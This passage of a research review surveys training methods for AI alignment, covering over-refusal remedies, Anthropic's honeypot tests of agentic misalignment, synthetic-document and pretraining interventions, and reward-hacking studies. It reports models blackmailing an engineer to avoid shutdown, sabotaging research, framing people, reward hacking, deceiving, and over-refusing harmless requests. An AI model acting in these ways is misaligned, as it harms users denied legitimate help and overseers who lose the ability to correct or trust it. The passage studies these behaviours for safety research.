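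One remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless requests that look like harmful ones, with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a particular word appears. This may not be enough with supervised fine-tuning alone. MSafeTemp includes such requests, but most of the models trained on it still became stricter after supervised fine-tuning.

Another remedy is to have the model think about the request before deciding whether to answer. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried this by prompting existing chat models to explain each question before answering. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Gemma-7B's compliance rose from 52% to 68% and Llama-2-7B's from 84% to 94%. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2% or less.

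They then built the habit into the training data. Each of 15 pretrained models was fine-tuned on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests with refusals. In one version, the refusals were standard. In the other, a short explanation of the request came first, written either by GPT-4 or by the model itself. If $x$ is the request, $r$ the explanation and $y$ the refusal, the model learns

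$$\log P(r,y\mid x)=\log P(r\mid x)+\log P(y\mid x,r)$$

The last term makes the refusal depend on the explanation as well as the request. An explanation that the user wants to stop a computer program can lead the model to answer despite the word "kill".

After training on standard refusals, Llama-2-70B complied with only 64% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, although refusals made up a tenth of the data. When trained with GPT-4's explanations, it complied with 96%. Its compliance with harmful requests didn't change (0% on one test and 1% on another), and its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within one point. The training data contained no harmless look-alikes, so the explanations alone produced the gain.

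Explanations written by the models themselves helped less and sometimes made the models slightly less safe. Gemma-2-9B complied with 7% of the requests in one harmful set after standard training, 10% after training with its own explanations and 3% after training with GPT-4's. Adding explanations to only some of the refusals also worked less well. When half the refusals had explanations, Llama-2-7B first advised against killing the Python process, then gave vague suggestions about restarting the computer.

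Si and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and their harmful requests included no tricks to get around a refusal. Their results don't show whether an attacker could exploit the explanation step, for example by describing a harmful request in harmless terms.

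## When does the steering carry over to new situations?

Most of the toxicity studies trained and tested models on the same kind of prompt, so they show little about how models behave in unfamiliar situations. Si and colleagues' work is more informative because training on refusals with explanations made models more willing to answer a kind of harmless request that wasn't in the training data. The most detailed evidence is about a different problem, how AI agents behave. Agents are models that act through tools such as email.

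In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call this agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced it. They used three honeypots, staged situations in which a model could reach its goal unethically, by blackmail, by sabotaging research, or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time.

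### Demonstrations and reasons

They first tried training on examples of good conduct. Claude generated many scenarios similar to the honeypots, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't misbehave. This is much like targeted sampling with a yes-or-no score. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, although they all showed the right behavior in very similar situations.

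The researchers then changed how they generated the assistant's answers. They added a temporary system prompt about, for example, opposing deception and leaving final decisions to humans, and removed it before training. The assistant still declined the bait, but now tended to discuss its ethics and values as well. After training on the best of these datasets, the rate was about 3%.

In the third dataset, which had no honeypots, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer.

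| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant declines and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size on a test that required the model to act. "Reasons" here means the explanation that the user can read, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking step.

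### How Anthropic wrote the advice

The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's intended character and values, into small sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly important problem, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
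4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, using a temporary system prompt that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it as well as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the rate of misaligned actions to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. A developer who stopped at step 5 would have had sensible answers to the same dilemmas, but would probably have concluded that advice data doesn't work.

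Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The ablation is strong evidence that the quality of the answers matters, but it doesn't quite show that the reasons matter more, because the final rewrite could also have changed an answer's recommendation, tone and thoroughness. The two honeypot datasets make a better comparison, since the assistant declines the bait in both, but the temporary system prompt may also have changed more than the reasons. Hidden traits also pass most easily between copies of a model when the teacher has a system prompt that the student never sees, as it does here, so the visible text may not account for the whole gain.

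A small independent experiment suggests that part of the benefit of including reasons in training data can come from something other than their content. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then asked it other kinds of questions. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But a sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems produced 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Other irrelevant sentences helped less, and none came close to the stated reason. A study of reasons therefore needs a control with irrelevant text in the same place, and the Claude experiments don't report one.

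### Training too close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment that looks for many kinds of misconduct. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot results but did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on synthetic honeypots. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

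Training on the test scenarios therefore made misconduct harder to detect but not much rarer. The problem resembles using Perspective API both to select training data and to evaluate the model, except that here the training data and the test share a type of situation rather than a classifier.

Variety in the training data also helped, even when the variety seemed irrelevant. Anthropic took reinforcement learning tasks in which users make harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model never needed, and made the system prompts more varied. Honeypot results improved faster during training, although the users' requests were the same.

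In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report even broader carry-over from work at OpenAI. They wrote synthetic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and mixed a small amount of them into ordinary reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, the model did better than a baseline with the same amount of training. Training on the health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded) and deception in other fields.

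These gains didn't require training on documents about good character first. *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar result for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where fine-tuning on chats was enough to instill positive traits that held up in unfamiliar situations. So the effects of training on example conversations can carry over widely if the conversations are good and varied enough, and the weak result from Anthropic's filtered transcripts shouldn't be taken as a limit on demonstrations in general.

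### Documents about good conduct

Synthetic document training is based on a different explanation of why models misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model acts the way its pretraining text leads it to expect an AI to act. Much of the science fiction in that text shows AIs turning on people. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario wasn't named Claude.

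They therefore trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave them ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. The 65% isn't comparable with the 22% above because it covers blackmail alone, in a model that had only generic chat training, while the 22% is an average over three tests of the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

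The stories describe an AI character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and many show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

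#### How documents change what examples teach

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolate one way documents could help steering carry over. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different sets of documents about a model's intended values. In one set, the model prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and in the other because they are American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on politics.

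The fine-tuning examples fitted both values, so they couldn't settle which one the model learned. Bayes' rule describes the situation. For two possible values $A$ and $B$ and a set of examples $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both values explain the examples equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the outcome depends only on the second ratio, the prior odds. Documents can change those odds before fine-tuning begins. The comparison with Bayesian reasoning is useful for several of the results below, although training a network doesn't match it exactly.

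Chloe Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using documents about why a model shouldn't cling to its own survival. They compared this with fine-tuning on conversations that include written-out reasoning.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach the same rate. But with enough conversations, fine-tuning with reasoning did about as well on Qwen3-32B, where both methods brought the rate close to zero. On this test, the documents mainly reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed.

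De la Fuente and Conmy found that the released models had also become worse at graduate-level science questions, an effect the original study didn't measure. They trace this to the fine-tuning stage, in which the student imitates reasoning that Claude wrote. Mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated prompts reversed most of the decline and kept the good behavior.

#### Do the documents need to give reasons?

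Chloe Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The explanations were better than the subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

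In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found no such benefit. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same rules but different motivations, and the resulting models behaved much the same. However, the version with reasons derived every rule from America's interests. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, which is a much less direct reason than why the harm is bad. The experiment is therefore good evidence that not every rationale helps, but weaker evidence that good explanations don't.

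### Starting during pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn how an AI behaves from what they read about AI. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and film plots in which an AI faces a temptation and either resists it or gives in.

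The test has 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of them, the researchers generated documents about similar scenarios, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They based the other questions on a textbook and generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
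|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, as in the work on harmful web text. The advantage remained after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Models trained on these documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests. Developers may not have to restart pretraining, because adding the documents only in the last 1% of it gave nearly the same result after post-training (15.2%, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout).

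Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and even the textbook questions cover the same subjects as the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a harder test. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then gave it reasoning training without any safety training. The documents still had the expected effect on the original questions, but it was smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on documents about good AIs scored about as well as models trained on documents about bad AIs, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. All three had about the same average score on agent tasks.

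The documents may have mostly made the model more aware of the topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The experiment doesn't contradict Model Spec Midtraining, where the documents explained principles instead of describing only scenarios and needed fine-tuning on good conduct to work well. But it makes the fall from 45% to 9% a poor guide to how a deployed agent would behave.

### Documents against question–answer pairs

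Studies so far don't show whether the document format itself makes a difference. Kutasov and colleagues compared the formats by converting documents about the constitution into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values. Models trained on the documents recalled the content better and invented less, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats mostly teach them how to use what they know.

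*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared documents with question–answer pairs as ways to teach compassion for animals, a value that ordinary safety training hardly touches. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports in which concern for animals leads to better results, and another on a similar number of question–answer pairs. They had a judge model score the answers to 26 questions about animals, then repeated the test after further training on ordinary instructions.

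| Ordinary examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on question–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The initial gap is large, but the first model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on only 0.19 million, because the documents were longer and the second model trained only on the answers. The experiment therefore compares two typical ways of training, and the format may have had little to do with the result. In the last row, ordinary instructions that didn't mention animals also raised the second model's score by 11 points, so the test partly measures skill at answering questions.

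The study's better evidence of carry-over is that models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion toward people than models trained on documents about urban density did, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. That difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

### What later training can undo

Developers usually keep training a model after safety training, so carry-over to new situations is of limited use if later training erases it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they had chosen tasks that reward harmlessness, so the reinforcement learning encouraged the same behavior as the documents.

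In a harder test, De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two of Chloe Li's models on harmless examples and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. If safety training cuts the rate of bad conduct from 50% to 10% and later training raises it to 30%, half of the improvement is gone. At their worst points, the model that had only been fine-tuned had lost 88% of its improvement, and the model that had trained on documents first had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that training on documents and then on examples of good conduct has longer-lasting effects than training on documents alone did in the animal study.

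Training that conflicts with the documents is far more damaging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored saving money reduced this to 13%.

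Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. Examples that fit both motives don't change the prior odds, while each conflicting example multiplies them. If each of the 164 conflicting examples were only 10% more likely under the money motive, together they would multiply the odds by $1.1^{164}$, or about six million. In conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally, so asking a model about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

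The same study tested rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without examples of anyone following them.

#### When the documents oppose an existing association

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives the clearest case of documents that changed what a model said without having the intended effect on what it did. Models that learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad misconduct. One known remedy is to tell the model, while it is being trained on tasks it can hack, that hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents beforehand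 could protect a model from this broader misconduct.

Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests until the model hacked nearly every time. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest in the document group, so the probability of this happening by chance is 0.8%. The documents seem to have increased misalignment, while the instruction during training still worked.

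Jose and Stastny's setting differs from Anthropic's in two important ways. They tried to make a bad habit harmless, and later training rewarded that habit, whereas Anthropic's documents described good conduct, and later training rewarded it or was neutral. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that training on documents can create an association but doesn't easily break one that pretraining has already established. As evidence, they trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, a link it didn't have before. Its moral reasoning did change once it learned to hack. However, Tice and Kutasov's groups seem to have weakened an existing association, between AI and misbehavior. Perhaps learning to hack revived the old association in Jose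 and Stastny's model, while nothing in the other groups' later training did. Jose and Stastny's document set was also small compared with a company's full training, and a better one might have worked.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar limit for a sequence of character training that included documents, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After this training, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised in one particular way. The character training slowed the change in behavior but didn't prevent it. Halfway through, the model answered 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for a model without character training, but by the end the two were about equal. The character-trained model argued that its rules didn't apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model.

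### Which lessons apply to toxicity?

A developer who trains a model on toxic half-sentences should also test it on unfamiliar situations, such as long conversations that gradually become hostile.

Adding reasons to the training data may also help, but this is less certain. Keeping the least toxic of several candidates resembles the method behind Anthropic's first dataset, which was selected for good conduct regardless of motive. A natural next step would be to rewrite the selected answer to include reasons, and the moral education data in SafeLM's pretraining is a rough precedent. But reasons may matter less for toxic wording than for refusals, since DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless text without explanations was enough to reduce toxicity in 17 languages. An explanation also doesn't fit naturally into the continuation of a half-sentence. It could lower the toxicity score just by adding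 mild text, so a comparison would need a control with equally long and equally mild text that gives no reasons.

Nobody seems to have tested whether training on stories about AIs that stay calm under abuse lowers EMT. These stories would have to overcome a strong association from pretraining, because abusive text on the web tends to be followed by more abuse. If a developer tries them, the results in *Shallow Beliefs* are a reason to score the model's output rather than rely on its descriptions of its own behavior.

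Some evidence suggests that training against toxicity may not reduce other harms. The safety data that Tice and colleagues used after pretraining dealt mainly with toxicity and misuse. It made the model trained on good examples slightly more likely to choose misaligned actions such as deception, which they attribute to the mismatch between the data and the test. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a less toxic model to be more honest.

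### And to other languages?

Tice and colleagues trained only on English, and none of these studies seems to have compared languages. Refusal training can produce gains in languages absent from the training data, so principles taught in English will probably carry over to some extent to other languages the model knows well. It is unknown whether principles carry over better than examples. They might do better because they are less tied to particular words, or worse because the model has to apply an argument in a language in which it reasons poorly.

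Anthropic's recipe would be hard to reproduce in a low-resource language because its most important step is a rewrite by a model that can express careful judgement. Rewriting in English and then translating could lose the nuances that the rewrite added.

General principles also don't include the knowledge needed to recognise local harms. In experiments by Aakanksha and colleagues, training on local harms reduced global ones too, so local examples may be a better starting point than English principles alone. Nobody seems to have tried combining the two by training on local examples with answers that explain what makes an expression harmful.
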